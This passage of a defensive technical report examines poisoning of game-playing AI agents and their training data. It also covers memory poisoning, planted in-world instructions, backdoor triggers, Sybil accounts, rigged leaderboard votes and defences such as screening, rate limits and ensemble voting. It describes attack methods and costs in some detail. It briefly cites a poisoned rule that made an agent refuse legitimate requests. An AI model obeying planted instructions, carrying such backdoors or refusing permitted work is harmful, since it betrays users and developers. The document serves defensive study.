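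A studio can check a player's mod against its own copy of the game without the mod. It can save the state of the game, apply the agent's recorded action in both versions and compare the results. A mod deserves a close look if it sometimes ignores one particular action, or replaces other actions just after a certain object appears. The studio has to run this comparison many times, since a cue that appears on 0.3% of steps will be absent from most short tests.

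### Corrupted memory and corrupted weights

Some agents keep written records of past tasks and read the relevant ones before starting a new task. A participant who gets a false statement into those records can mislead the agent for a long time without changing its weights. This attack, called memory poisoning, becomes data poisoning only if someone trains a model on the results.

*When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (Ahn and Chang, 2026) studied planted content in teams of three language-model agents that discuss multiple-choice questions and then vote. One malicious agent helped its team answer a question correctly but added a false "correction" meant for a later question. In the simpler of two memory systems, the team stored the whole discussion because the answer had been right. When a similar question came up, the system retrieved the discussion as an example of past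 success.

The attack success rate here is the share of questions that the team would otherwise have answered correctly but now answered with the attacker's chosen wrong option:

| Condition | Reasoning questions | Common misconceptions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker argues for the wrong answer, no false record | 3.6% | 18.1% | 11.9% |
| False record, attacker absent | 22.9% | 60.2% | 49.3% |
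| False record, attacker points it out | 32.5% | 79.5% | 79.1% |
| The same, after an auditing agent reviews the discussions | 15.7% | 45.8% | 67.2% |

The agents usually rejected the claim when a teammate made it, but often accepted it when it came from their own records. They resisted best on reasoning questions, where they could work out the answer themselves. In a more selective memory system, which organises past experience before reusing it, the full attack succeeded 22% to 40% of the time.

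The attacker had considerable advantages, including knowledge of the later question and up to three chances to plant the correction beforehand. The experiment also involved no game and no long sequences of actions. It still closely parallels environment poisoning, because in both cases a filter for successful sessions let the poison in. The filter selected sessions for a result, such as a right answer or a finished bridge, without checking the rest of their content.

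The difference between memory and weights matters most when a developer tries to repair the agent. A developer can find and delete a false record, but can't delete a backdoor the same way because no single weight holds it. To check which is the cause, the studio can start the helper with an empty memory and show it the same situation. If the helper still gives away the tools, the cause is probably in its weights or its standing instructions. Similarly, removing a player's false answer from EVE Online's help system should be enough, as long as no model has trained on it.

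Deleting a poisoned record isn't always enough, because some agents turn their records into general rules or reusable procedures. *SkillJack* (2026) points out that such a procedure may remain after the record is deleted. In *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, a single poisoned episode created an overly broad rule that made the agent refuse legitimate requests. Later harmless use weakened the rule's effect, but the rule stayed in memory. Developers therefore need to record which sessions each rule came from.

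A false record in memory can also affect the student's weights. If the studio's teacher reads the record, acts on it and finishes its task, the session enters the training set like any other. Deleting the record afterwards does not undo what a student has already learned from the session.

### From websites to game worlds

None of these experiments took place in a multi-player game, and how well their results apply to one depends largely on how the agent perceives the world. In a text game such as LIGHT, the agent would read a planted instruction in a room's description, much as the agents in τ-Bench read text from a corrupted tool, so those results are a reasonable guide.

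An agent that sees only video frames must be able to read the notice to follow it, and some agents can. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) describes an earlier attack, CHAI, in which signs placed in a scene steered drones and ground vehicles controlled by vision-language models, with success rates above 87% in tests on real robots. Those agents had already finished training, so the result is evidence about whether a teacher would obey a sign, not about what a student would learn. An agent that can't understand written instructions may ignore the notice, but it could still learn to associate an object with an action.

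Acting on the instruction is also harder in a game. An agent can leak data with a single tool call, but to take tools to a chest it must find the chest, reach it and open it. In *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave false descriptions of a scene to a language model that planned an agent's actions in three simulators of household and tabletop tasks. With one model, about 99% of the plans adopted the attacker's goal, but only about 46% of the runs achieved it. With another, the figures were 79% and 46%. Their attacker altered the planner's description of its surroundings, which a participant could do only in some games, and they did not train anything on the sessions. Even so, a studio that counts how often its teacher agrees to a planted instruction may overestimate how many harmful sessions it will record.

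How often the teacher would encounter planted content is also unknown. In the web experiment, the researchers chose where to put the instruction. In a large game, a teacher may never come across a notice in a remote valley, but a notice at the entrance to a popular level could appear in thousands of sessions. Human players would see it there too and might report it. They wouldn't see text in an object's hidden description or in a field that only software reads, which is the closest equivalent in a game to the hidden text on a web page.

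Games are worse than the web in one respect, because the studio's helper works in the same world where the teacher collected its sessions. Any player who can build there can put the notice up beside the helper, whereas a web attacker has to hope that the trained agent returns to a page they control.

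## Limiting who can contribute and how much

Most of the attacks described so far use something that a studio can ration, such as sessions, votes or places to build. Before it examines any recordings, the studio has four decisions to make:

1. who may enter the game
2. whose sessions may become training data
3. how much each person may supply
4. when new data join the training set

A game can admit anyone but train its agent only on data from players who meet a further condition. The studio loses some data this way but no customers. The condition has to cover everyone who shaped a session. If a player who has passed every check is following one stranger's instructions in a level made by another, those strangers decide much of what the agent learns from that player.

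| Option | What it stops | What it costs | How an attacker gets round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open accounts with a login | Anonymous abuse that the studio can't count or ban | Very little | Opens more accounts |
| Verified identity | Cheap accounts in bulk | Players who can't or won't prove who they are | Buys verified accounts or rents real people |
| Invitation | Strangers arriving in large numbers | Slow growth and a narrow circle of players | Gets a few accounts in, then invites the rest |
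| Paid and vetted contributors | Anonymous outsiders | Wages and variety | Gets hired, or bribes a contractor |
| Qualification task | People who can't or won't follow instructions | A few minutes of each honest person's time | Does the task properly once |
| Hidden check task | Carelessness and simple bots | Some sessions that yield no new data | Misbehaves only where there are no checks |
| Reputation | New throwaway accounts | Data from honest newcomers | Builds up or buys a good record |
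| Waiting period | Attackers in a hurry | Fresh data | Prepares the accounts early |

The entries on reputation and waiting periods rest mostly on reasoning rather than experiments.

### Why one person can look like fifty

The studio sees accounts rather than people, so a limit on each person works only if one person can't easily hold many accounts. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur showed why it is hard to stop someone from holding many accounts in a computer network with no central authority to check identities. The only way to show that two accounts belong to different participants is to have them do something that one participant couldn't do alone, such as solving two demanding puzzles at the same time.

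Such a test has two weaknesses. An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as ρ participants, so if a cheap laptop can solve the puzzle, a powerful server can pass as many participants. Everyone must also take the test at the same time. Otherwise, the attacker can use the same machine to pass it with one account after another, without limit. The picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots (CAPTCHAs) have this problem, because one person can solve fifty in a row.

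If a newcomer needs q existing members to vouch for them, an attacker who controls q accounts can admit any number of others. A studio that relies on invitations should therefore give each account only a few invitations and record who invited whom, so that it can use one bad account to find the attacker's others.

A studio is itself a central authority, so Douceur's result does not apply to it if it can tell people apart. It usually relies on identification by a phone company, a bank or a government. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that the authority must give each person exactly one identity, and that Douceur offered no method of ensuring this.

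### What a fake account costs

Many services send a code by text message to check that each account is linked to a phone. In December 2025, the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* introduced an index of the price of buying these verifications. Average prices over the year to July 2025 were $0.08 in Russia, $0.10 in the UK, $0.26 in the US, $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID rules. Discord, a chat service popular with players, and the gaming platform Steam were among the sites with the largest stocks of fake accounts.

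Many of these verifications fail. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large provider's codes worked 21% of the time and another's worked more than 90% of the time. Much of the difference came from virtual phone numbers, which many platforms now block. If only 21% of codes work, a verification priced at 26 cents effectively costs about $1.24. Blocking virtual numbers is therefore worthwhile, but it won't stop a well-funded rival company.

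A studio can also overestimate the attacker's costs by forgetting that several accounts may share a phone number. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, give the cost of g accounts as

K × ⌈g / m⌉ + g × c

where K is the price of a phone number, m is how many accounts it can verify, c is what each account costs on top, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Suppose a number costs $5 and each account costs another 10 cents. Fifty accounts cost $255 if each needs its own number, but only $55 if five can share one. Using published prices, Maleki and colleagues found that counting one number per account overstated the attacker's costs by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. They also cite a study of Google accounts in which numbers that supported at least five accounts were behind 58% of the abusive ones.

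The studio can fix this by lowering m. An honest player with one account pays nothing extra, whereas a higher price for phone numbers would burden everyone. Families that share a phone would still have a problem.

### Proof that an account belongs to a person

Proof-of-personhood schemes are meant to show that a different human is behind each account. *Personhood Credentials* (2025) describes several types, including online tests that only a human should pass, vouching between members, and iris scans.

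World ID, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, is the best-known scheme that uses iris scans. Torpey (2026), in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*, describes its Orb, a sphere that photographs a person's face and irises to confirm that they are a unique human. According to Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication, but some aren’t buying it*, the company says 18 million users have scanned their irises. Gaming is one of the industries it hopes to sell to. A studio could require World ID only if most of its players were willing to have their irises scanned. The studio would probably also have to pay, since Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity* describes plans to charge the applications that use the service.

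One person can control many accounts even when a scheme verifies that each account belongs to a different human. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024), in *Compressed to 0*, followed Idena, a blockchain network whose members regularly had to prove that they were unique people. "Puppeteers" soon controlled pools of these members, and at best paid them for taking the test. By May 2022, according to Ohlhaver and Nikulin (2024), in *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood*, 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of the accounts, and three of them controlled about 19%. Idena paid its members rewards, which gave puppeteers a reason to collect accounts that they might not have in a game. But an attacker who wants to poison an agent also has a reason to collect accounts, and may need far fewer people.

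According to *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026), requiring a credential limits contributors only to the extent that nobody can resell, share or automate it. When a studio replaces phone verification with a personhood check, the main effect is that an attacker has to pay for an afternoon of someone's time instead of a phone code.

Iris scans and passport checks put players' privacy at considerable risk. If iris data leaks, players can't replace it as they would a password. According to Biometric Update, World, which scans irises, faces bans or regulatory action in Spain, Germany, Brazil, Hong Kong, Portugal, Kenya and South Korea. A studio that collects passports instead has to protect them from thieves, and many of its players may be children. A studio can reduce the harm by asking for proof only from players who want to contribute training data.

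Anonymous credentials are less intrusive. Systems such as Privacy Pass can give each user a fixed quota of tokens without revealing who spends them. A player could attach one token to each session, and the studio would know that nobody had exceeded the limit. However, if the studio can't link a player's sessions, it can't find the player's other sessions after discovering that one is poisoned.

### Paid contributors and the public they replace

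Hiring contributors avoids most of these problems, because the studio knows whom it is paying and can check their work before paying them again. Both SIMA projects hired contributors, but this is expensive, as the cost comparison in LIGHT showed.

A more serious objection is that paid contributors don't behave like the public. Shuster and colleagues argued in their report on BlenderBot 3 that data from paid workers may not reflect ordinary users' interests, because the researchers' instructions largely determine what the data contain. Ratings can differ too. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, cite a study in which workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork site, rated machine-written text very differently than school teachers did. A helper agent trained only with contractors may cope badly with a partner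 who changes their mind, types in slang or wanders off.

The objection is sound, but public data also has a bias, since the keenest players may supply most of it. Identity checks can add another bias. Huang and colleagues warn that people may use a site differently once they are no longer anonymous.

A studio can get some of the benefits of both public players and contractors by counting which areas players visit and what they ask their partners to do, then giving contractors the same mix of tasks. Players could still distort the counts, but they would not supply the actions that the agent copies. The contractors can play in a closed copy of the world, away from the public's notices and levels. The studio would then test the agent with ordinary players, without training on those sessions.

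### Qualification tasks and hidden checks

Contributors can also show they are reliable by doing the work well. Ju and colleagues used two tests to check the crowdworkers they paid to judge messages from BlenderBot 3's users. Workers first had to pass a qualification test of five conversations. The researchers then hid a conversation with a known answer in each worker's assignment, and discarded all the judgements of anyone who got it wrong.

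A studio could do the same with recordings in which the helper agent has clearly succeeded or failed, or with saved games that have one obviously sensible next move. If a rater gives wrong answers on a share w of recordings and meets k hidden checks, the chance of failing at least one is

1 − (1 − w)^k

provided that the checks look like everything else. A careless rater who is wrong half the time has a 97% chance of failing one of five checks. An attacker who lies about only 2% of recordings has a 10% chance. If those lies all concern drawbridges and none of the checks shows a drawbridge, the chance is zero.

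Hidden checks therefore usually catch lazy contributors but often miss careful attackers. The studio can improve the checks by drawing some from the rare situations where it has little honest data. Reusing the same checks is risky because contributors talk to each other and can learn to recognise them.

### Rigged votes on Chatbot Arena

Researchers have measured how many false votes an attacker needs to change the rankings on Chatbot Arena, a public site that compares chatbots. A visitor types a prompt, sees replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The studies did not measure the effect on a trained agent, but a studio that collects ratings from strangers also risks receiving false ones.

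Huang and colleagues worked with the site's developers to simulate attacks using past votes. Their attacker trained a simple classifier to recognise one model by its wording, with over 95% accuracy, and voted for that model whenever it appeared. Raising the fifth-placed model by one position took 322 votes, and raising it to first place took 3,127. The attacker had to enter far more prompts than votes, 18,000 to gain one position, because the chosen model rarely came up.

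They give the total cost of such an attack as

⌈N / m⌉ × account price + N × cost per action + cost of the classifier

where N is the number of actions and m is the most that one account may take. Without defences, one account is enough and actions cost almost nothing, so the attacker pays only about $440 for the classifier. Logins raise the account price and rate limits lower m. Huang and colleagues suggest basing the limit on honest behaviour, for example on how many prompts the median user enters.

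A site can also raise the cost per action by ignoring votes on prompts that someone has used before. The attacker would then have to prepare a new prompt each time, at about $2.20, and the single position would cost roughly $40,000. This might not work against a company promoting its own model, because the company could hide a recognisable pattern in the model's replies.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more efficient attack. The site calculates all scores together, so a vote between two other models can also raise the rank of the attacker's model. In an idealised simulation, 20,000 rigged votes raised the chosen models by about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker voted only in match-ups that included the chosen model. Smaller gains took only hundreds of votes. Adding 100,000 honest votes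 reduced the attacker's gain by about one place.

They also tested three defences:

| Defence | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend users who abstain 100 times in a row | Removed 80% of a simple attack's gain | The attacker can vote at random instead of abstaining |
| Flag users whose votes differ from normal voting | Caught random voters and one of the two efficient attacks | When about 20% of the votes were normal, detection fell to 20% and the attacker lost under 15% of the gain |
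| Discard votes that contradict a clear favourite | Reduced the gain | The efficient attacks still gained six or seven places under the strictest setting |

These were simulations, and as of January 2025 Chatbot Arena's operators knew of no real attempt to manipulate its ranking. Huang and colleagues concede that defences can only make an attack more expensive, because a wealthy attacker could hire many people to cast votes that look legitimate.

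### How much each account may supply

Suppose 100 poisoned sessions are enough to plant a backdoor, as in one of the tool-use experiments by Boisvert and colleagues. The attacker needs 5 accounts if the studio accepts at most 20 sessions from each, and 50 accounts if it accepts at most 2.

The limit also removes honest data. In this example, 2,100 honest players produced 10,000 sessions: 100 enthusiasts played 60 each, 400 regulars played 6 each, and 1,600 people played once. The table assumes an account costs 26 cents for a free game that requires a phone verification code and $30 for a game that each player has to buy.

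| Limit per account | Accounts needed | Cost at $0.26 each | Cost at $30 each | Honest sessions kept | Poisoned share of the final data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | $0.26 | $30 | 10,000 | 1.0% |
| 20 sessions | 5 | $1.30 | $150 | 6,000 | 1.6% |
| 2 sessions | 50 | $13 | $1,500 | 2,600 | 3.7% |

A limit on sessions is only useful if accounts are expensive. In the free game, the stricter limit isn't worth adopting, because the studio loses another 3,400 honest sessions, many of them from its most skilled players, while the attacker pays only $11.70 more. The attacker also has to play 100 sessions of 20 minutes under either limit. If that labour costs $5 an hour, the whole attack costs $168 with the looser limit and $180 with the stricter one. In the $30 game, the figures are $317 and $1,667.

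As the last column shows, an attacker who pays for all 50 accounts ends up with a larger share of the data, because the limit has removed so much honest play. The attack is also harder to detect, since each account now provides only two sessions to judge it by.

Basing each account's limit on its reputation can save some of the honest data. The studio could accept 2 sessions from a new account and 60 from one with several months of normal play and no failed checks. If all the enthusiasts and regulars qualify for the higher limit, the studio keeps all 10,000 sessions. But the attacker then needs only two established accounts. The Cambridge researchers found small vendors who resell existing accounts or build them up by hand. The studio should therefore limit even trusted players, based on the price of an established account.

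It is often better to limit how much each account can contribute from a rare situation. In the flooded mine, for example, a limit of one session per account would remove few or none of the 20 honest sessions, but an attacker who needs 100 poisoned sessions there would need 100 accounts. The studio should also limit the minutes it accepts from each of those sessions, or the attacker will stay longer. These limits don't help if the trigger is a situation the studio hasn't thought of.

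Builders need a separate limit, because when a builder plants a notice that corrupts other people's sessions, those sessions count against their allowances, not the builder's. The studio should cap how many training sessions come from any one level, and from all of one builder's levels combined.

### When new data join the training set

A studio can train agents only on sessions from accounts that have existed for a minimum time, and it can hold each session for a while before using it. The minimum account age forces an attacker to plan ahead or buy old accounts. The delay gives the studio time to find the cheaters and bots it already looks for, and to remove their data before any agent learns from it.

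Suppose the studio finds and bans 10% of an attacker's remaining accounts each week. After 12 weeks, 28% are left, so an attacker who needs to still have 50 accounts must start with about 177. Those cost only $46 at 26 cents each, but more than $5,300 at $30 each. The 10% is a guess, and the rate would be much lower for an attacker who plays normally except when poisoning the data.

Waiting to train also denies the attacker quick feedback. If the agent learned from each day's play, a poisoner could try an attack one day and see the next whether it had worked. Training in large batches, as BlenderBot 3's developers planned to do, allows far fewer attempts. A studio can make attacks even harder to plan by not announcing which weeks of play it will use.

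The delay is a drawback whenever the game changes. After an update that alters how bridges work, the helper learns the wrong method from three-month-old sessions. The studio could shorten the wait for contractors' sessions in new content and keep the full wait for everyone else's.

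## Screening sessions and limiting the harm of those that pass

Account limits and waiting periods reduce the number of bad sessions but don't eliminate them. Screening means deciding, before training, which sessions or contributors to keep, down-weight or remove. The studio doesn't know which sessions are bad, so it has to compare each one with other play and look for disagreement.

### Helpers and trolls in SafetyMix

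The user-level methods in this section go back to SafetyMix, the benchmark that Ju and colleagues built in 2022. Each simulated user contributes about ten messages and labels each one safe or unsafe. A classifier then learns from those labels to recognise unsafe messages. Crowdworkers had written and labelled the messages for an earlier project, so the researchers knew the true labels and could add false ones in a controlled way. They defined one kind of helper and six kinds of troll:

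| User | Messages | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Helper | Ordinary | Correct |
| Ordinary troll | Ordinary | 80% reversed |
| Master troll | Hard | 80% reversed |
| Lazy troll | Ordinary | 80% replaced at random |
| Safe troll | Ordinary and hard | Always "safe" |
| Unsafe troll | Ordinary and hard | Always "unsafe" |
| Gaslight troll | Hard and unsafe only | Always "safe" |

The hard messages are meant to fool a classifier. An insult without any swear words is one example.

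In each test, half of the users were helpers and half were trolls of a single kind. With ordinary trolls, this made about 40% of the labels false, far more than most studios would face. The training set had only 200 messages because the researchers wanted the task to be difficult.

They looked for false labels by cross-checking the data against itself:

1. Split the training messages into k parts, called folds.
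2. Set one fold aside, train a classifier on the others, and use it to predict the labels in the fold it hasn't seen.
3. Repeat this for every fold, so that each message has a prediction from a classifier that didn't learn from it.
4. Remove every message whose label disagrees with its prediction.
5. Train a classifier on what remains, and use it to clean the validation set, a further 24 messages that help decide when to stop training.
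6. Train the final classifier on the cleaned data.

This can work even when many labels are false. If 60% of the labels on a certain kind of message are true, a classifier trained on them will mostly predict the true label, so its predictions will differ from the false ones.

That procedure filters individual examples. The researchers also filtered by user, discarding everything from users whose labels disagreed with the predictions more than a set share of the time. A combined filter removed the worst users first, then the remaining suspicious messages individually.

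The table shows the final classifier's error rate on 1,000 clean messages. Safe and unsafe messages count equally, so guessing would give 50%.

| What the filter removed | No trolls | Ordinary | Master | Safe | Unsafe | Lazy | Gaslight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% | 31% | 29% | 21% | 22% | 16% | 21% |
| Suspicious messages | 5% | 19% | 18% | 20% | 21% | 8% | 31% |
| Suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 23% | 20% | 21% | 13% | 38% |
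| Suspicious users, then messages | 5% | 12% | 11% | 10% | 10% | 8% | 28% |
| Messages with a low soft user score | 4% | 15% | 14% | 17% | 21% | 9% | 30% |
| Exactly the troll data (perfect removal) | 4% | 8% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 6% | 5% |

The combined filter cut the error from 31% to 12% against ordinary trolls, while filtering by example alone cut it to 19%. Perfect removal would have cut it to 8%, still above the 4% for a dataset without trolls, because removal leaves less data to learn from.

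Removing whole users did worse than removing single messages. An ordinary troll labels one message in five correctly, and removing the user discards those messages too. Reversing the label of a suspicious message gave an error of 23%, which was also worse than removing the message.

Screening does some harm even when nobody is misbehaving. When all the users were helpers, the combined filter raised the error from 4% to 5% because it mistook some honest labels for false ones. In a game, it would probably also mistake some inventive play for misbehavior.

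### Why the filters failed against gaslight trolls

With gaslight trolls, every filter in the table made the classifier worse. The combined filter raised the error from 21% to 28%.

Cross-checking depends on correct labels for similar messages. If a troll marks a plain insult as safe, the label stands out because helpers have marked other plain insults as unsafe. But gaslight trolls write only hard unsafe messages, and in this test nobody else wrote hard messages, so every hard message in the training set was falsely labeled safe. A classifier trained on most of these messages learns to label them safe, so its predictions match the false labels in the fold it checks.

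It may also start to disagree with the helpers. The published detection rates imply that filtering by example removed about 12% of the false labels and about 29% of the honest ones.

That explanation is incomplete, because removing whole users caught 63% of the false labels without losing any honest ones, yet gave the worst result, an error of 38%. Ju and colleagues suspect that the hard messages and the one-sided labels combine to cause the problem, but they didn't test this. The validation set may also have contributed, since it came from the same users and the researchers used it to choose each filter's settings. Whatever the cause, a studio should train an agent on the sessions a filter keeps and test that agent on trusted tasks, as well as count the bad sessions the filter finds.

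As with the gaslight trolls, there is almost no honest play to contradict the attacker who supplied 98% of the play in the flooded mine. The same is true of anyone who plants a backdoor with a trigger that honest players never produce. Cross-checking therefore mainly defends against general damage in common situations.

### A trust score for each user

A filter can also take a user's record into account without throwing out everything they contributed. Ju and colleagues give each message the score

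score = α × f + (1 − α) × g

where f is the probability that the cross-checking classifier gives to the user's label, g is the average f of the same user's other messages, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. The filter removes messages that score below a cut-off.

Suppose that α and the cut-off are both 0.5. A troll's message has an f of 0.6, but the troll's other messages average 0.2, so it scores 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 and the filter removes it. A helper's message has an f of 0.4, but the helper's other messages average 0.9, so it scores 0.2 + 0.45 = 0.65 and stays. Filtering by example with the same cut-off would have kept the troll's message and removed the helper's.

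Anyone implementing the score should follow the paper's formula, because the description in the text contradicts it. In the formula, the second term disappears at α = 1, so the score depends on the message alone. According to the text, this happens at α = 0, but at that value the formula's score depends only on the user's other messages.

The soft score, the gentlest of the user-level filters, did no measurable harm when there were no trolls, but it barely helped against users who marked everything as unsafe.

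An attacker can get round this check by using Sybil accounts that contribute a single session each, which leaves no record to average, or by building up a good record first. If a player's other sessions average 0.9, the settings above let through any session with an f of at least 0.1. The studio can close most of this gap by also rejecting sessions whose own f is very low, regardless of the player's record.

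The researchers also tried the soft score on 527 real messages that people sent to BlenderBot 3. These users hadn't labelled their messages, so the researchers treated every message as though its author had marked it safe, as a gaslight troll would. For various values of α, the soft score identified bad messages better than filtering by example did. One likely reason this worked is that f came from a safety classifier trained on other data, so its standard for normal messages didn't come from the users under suspicion.

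### From labels to recorded play

A studio can apply these filters directly to ratings, such as Dora's marks for success and failure. Demonstrations need a different f, because a recorded action has no true label to predict. The studio could, for example, train a policy on other players' sessions and use the probability it assigns to each recorded action.

The studio should put all of an account's sessions in the same fold. Otherwise the checking model learns from some of an attacker's sessions before it screens the others.

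The studio also shouldn't average f over a whole session. Suppose the model gives ordinary actions a probability of 0.6 on average, and a player spends six seconds of a 20-minute session on actions with a probability of 0.01. The sabotage covers 60 of 12,000 steps, so it lowers the session's average only from 0.600 to 0.597, but the average over the lowest-scoring six seconds is 0.01. Honest players sometimes act strangely too, so the studio would need to compare this figure with the lowest-scoring six seconds of other sessions.

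Cheat detection is a sensible first check, since many online games already have it. It looks for inputs that a person is unlikely to produce or results that the unmodified game wouldn't allow. It can remove sessions with aim assistance, falsified logs and much automated play, including programs that an attacker uses to fill a dataset. But it won't detect a person who plays by hand, breaks no rules and mishandles every drawbridge. To catch that player, the studio has to judge whether an agent should copy the session, even if it was played fairly.

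The studio can also test new filters on sessions from accounts it has already banned, since these are known bad examples. If a filter can't pick them out from ordinary play, it probably won't find anything subtler.

### Weighting sessions by their likeness to vetted play

More recent work compares whole trajectories with a small set that the developer has checked. Pandian and Baheri (2025), in *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning*, train a second network, the discriminator, to tell vetted trajectories from those in the main dataset. For each trajectory in the main set it produces a number d between 0 and 1, which is higher when the trajectory looks more like the vetted ones. The trajectory's weight is then

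w = d / (1 − d)

but never less than 0.001 or more than 2. Training multiplies the trajectory's imitation loss by w.

If a session looks equally typical of both sets, d is 0.5 and the session has a normal weight of 1. With d = 0.2, the weight is 0.25, so the session has a quarter of its normal influence on the agent's training. With d = 0.9, the formula gives 9, and the cap reduces this to 2. The vetted trajectories only guide the weighting, and the agent doesn't train on them.

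Pandian and Baheri tested this on four simulated walking and running bodies. They corrupted between 20% and 100% of the trajectories by adding noise to the actions or observations, shuffling later observations, or reversing rewards. With 60% of the trajectories corrupted, the weighted agent kept more than 80% of its clean performance, while ordinary behavioural cloning kept roughly half. When there was little corruption, the weighting sometimes lowered performance by a few per cent.

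Their results at 100% corruption deserve less confidence. On one body, the weighted agent still did about four times as well as ordinary cloning, even though the main dataset had no clean trajectories left to weight more heavily. The paper's proof doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the dataset contains some clean data. With a cap of 2, the error bound is independent of the amount of corruption only while no more than half of the trajectories are bad.

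The corruption was also crude random noise spread over a whole trajectory, which is much easier to recognise than six seconds of deliberate sabotage. The experiments included no attacker who knew about the discriminator and adapted to it. In clean-label poisoning, every action is right, so a poisoned session may differ from a vetted one only in the cue.

*dataRLsec* (2026), another paper on the method, lists its practical limits. The method needs a clean reference set, which may not exist. It also assumes that the pattern of corruption doesn't change over time, and its discriminator requires extra computation. The reference set may have to be large, since Pandian and Baheri set aside 20% of the expert trajectories.

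If contractors supplied all the vetted play, the discriminator might learn to tell contractors from the public and down-weight honest players for typing in slang or taking an odd route. Vetting a sample of ordinary players' sessions from the same levels and weeks would make that less likely.

### Why some poison will remain

Suppose 100 of the studio's 10,000 sessions are poisoned, and its screening catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the honest ones. The screening removes 90 poisoned sessions and 495 honest ones. About 85% of the flagged sessions are honest, so a flag would be a poor basis for banning a player.

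Ten poisoned sessions remain, far fewer than the 100 conversations that planted a backdoor in one of the tool-use experiments, but more than the three episodes that were enough to freeze a robot arm. Real screening may do much worse. Guardrail models, for instance, missed most of the poison in recorded tool use. The studio therefore also needs a training method that tolerates some poisoned sessions.

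### Separate models and a vote

The studio can divide its contributors into groups that don't overlap, train a separate model on each group's sessions, and let the models vote on every action. A contributor who belongs to one group can then corrupt only one model's vote, however extreme their sessions are.

*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) applied this idea to offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed log. The researchers call COPA the first framework to certify such agents against poisoning, which means proving that no attack below a stated size could change a particular result. The proof covers even attacks that nobody has thought of yet, a guarantee no filter can offer.

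If the most popular action has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, the number of corrupted models that can't change the outcome is

K = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

where t is 1 if the rules would settle a tie in favour of the runner-up and 0 otherwise, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The division by 2 is there because a corrupted model can take a vote from one action and give it to the other.

Suppose 50 models vote 34 to 16 for laying the next plank rather than walking away. Corrupting eight of them could change the vote to 26 to 24 at worst, so the agent would still lay the plank. Corrupting nine could tie the vote at 25 each, and the result would then depend on the rule for ties.

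A studio would use this calculation in reverse, because it sees only the votes of models that may already be corrupted. If those votes are 34 to 16 and no more than eight groups contain poison, clean models would have chosen the same action.

Voting works particularly well against backdoors. Models trained without the trigger should not react to it, so they can outvote the few that were trained with it.

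#### How to form the groups

COPA assigns each trajectory to a group by a calculation on its contents, such as adding up the pixel values, and trains one model on each group. Adding one bad trajectory therefore affects one model. Replacing a good trajectory with a bad one can affect two, because the new trajectory may land in a different group. But a player with 20 sessions could affect 20 models. A studio should instead assign whole accounts to groups, so that all of a player's sessions train the same model.

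Even then, the protection depends on how many accounts the attacker has. If the studio assigns accounts to 50 groups at random, a accounts will reach an average of

50 × (1 − 0.98ᵃ)

groups. Ten accounts reach about nine, already more than a 34–16 vote can withstand. Fifty reach about 32, and no vote among 50 models can withstand that. The studio can do better by grouping accounts that share a phone number, a payment card or a chain of invitations.

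Sessions with several people are harder to divide into groups. If Ana is in one group and Ben in another, their session could carry Ana's bad instructions into Ben's group. A notice in Chidi's level could reach every group. The studio could use only sessions whose players all belong to the same group, and give each group different public levels, but this would waste a lot of data unless the game also paired players by group. Voting also doesn't protect against poison that all the models share, such as a backdoor in a downloaded model they all start from.

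#### What voting costs

Each model learns from a fiftieth of the data. In Wu and colleagues' tests, this mattered in some games and not in others:

| Test | Mean reward, one model trained on everything | Mean reward, vote of 50 models |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway (crossing a road) | 12.0 | 11.0 |
| Breakout (bouncing a ball) | 97.6 | 60.3 |
| Highway (driving in traffic) | 28.9 | 29.1 |

The Breakout scores varied so much between runs that the size of the loss is uncertain. Running 50 models also takes longer. With a more elaborate voting rule, an episode took about 31 times as long in Freeway and 54 times as long in Breakout.

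The protection can be weak in rare situations. If the studio has only 20 honest sessions from the flooded mine, at least 30 of its 50 models have no honest play there to learn from, and their votes may be close to guesses. A narrow vote there gives almost no guarantee. The studio could make the helper wait for its partner whenever the vote is close, but then an attacker who wants an idle helper would only need to make the vote close.

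Adding up votes from several recent steps can widen the margin. In an example from Wu and colleagues, six models split 3 to 3 at the current step, so one corrupted model could change the action. Over the last seven steps, they had voted 36 to 6 for the same action, and the decision could withstand two corrupted models. This helped in Freeway, where the best action is usually to keep moving forward. But combining four steps lowered rewards where the agent must react quickly, cutting the mean reward of the 50-model vote from 60.3 to 15.0 in Breakout and from 29.1 to 13.4 in Highway.

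A larger dataset doesn't by itself raise the number of corrupted sessions that a vote can withstand. Even a unanimous vote of 50 models withstands at most 25 corrupted sessions, which in Freeway was about 0.02% of the 121,892 trajectories. But a larger dataset lets the studio divide the sessions into more groups, and so train more models, while still giving each model enough examples.

### One action or a whole episode

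A guarantee for each single action may not protect a whole session. Suppose the helper makes 12,000 decisions in a session, and the vote's margin is wide enough to withstand eight corrupted groups in 99.9% of them. An attacker who controls eight groups might still be able to change the other 12. Changing one decision while the helper is halfway across a drawbridge may ruin the session. A changed decision also leaves the helper in a situation that the original check didn't cover.

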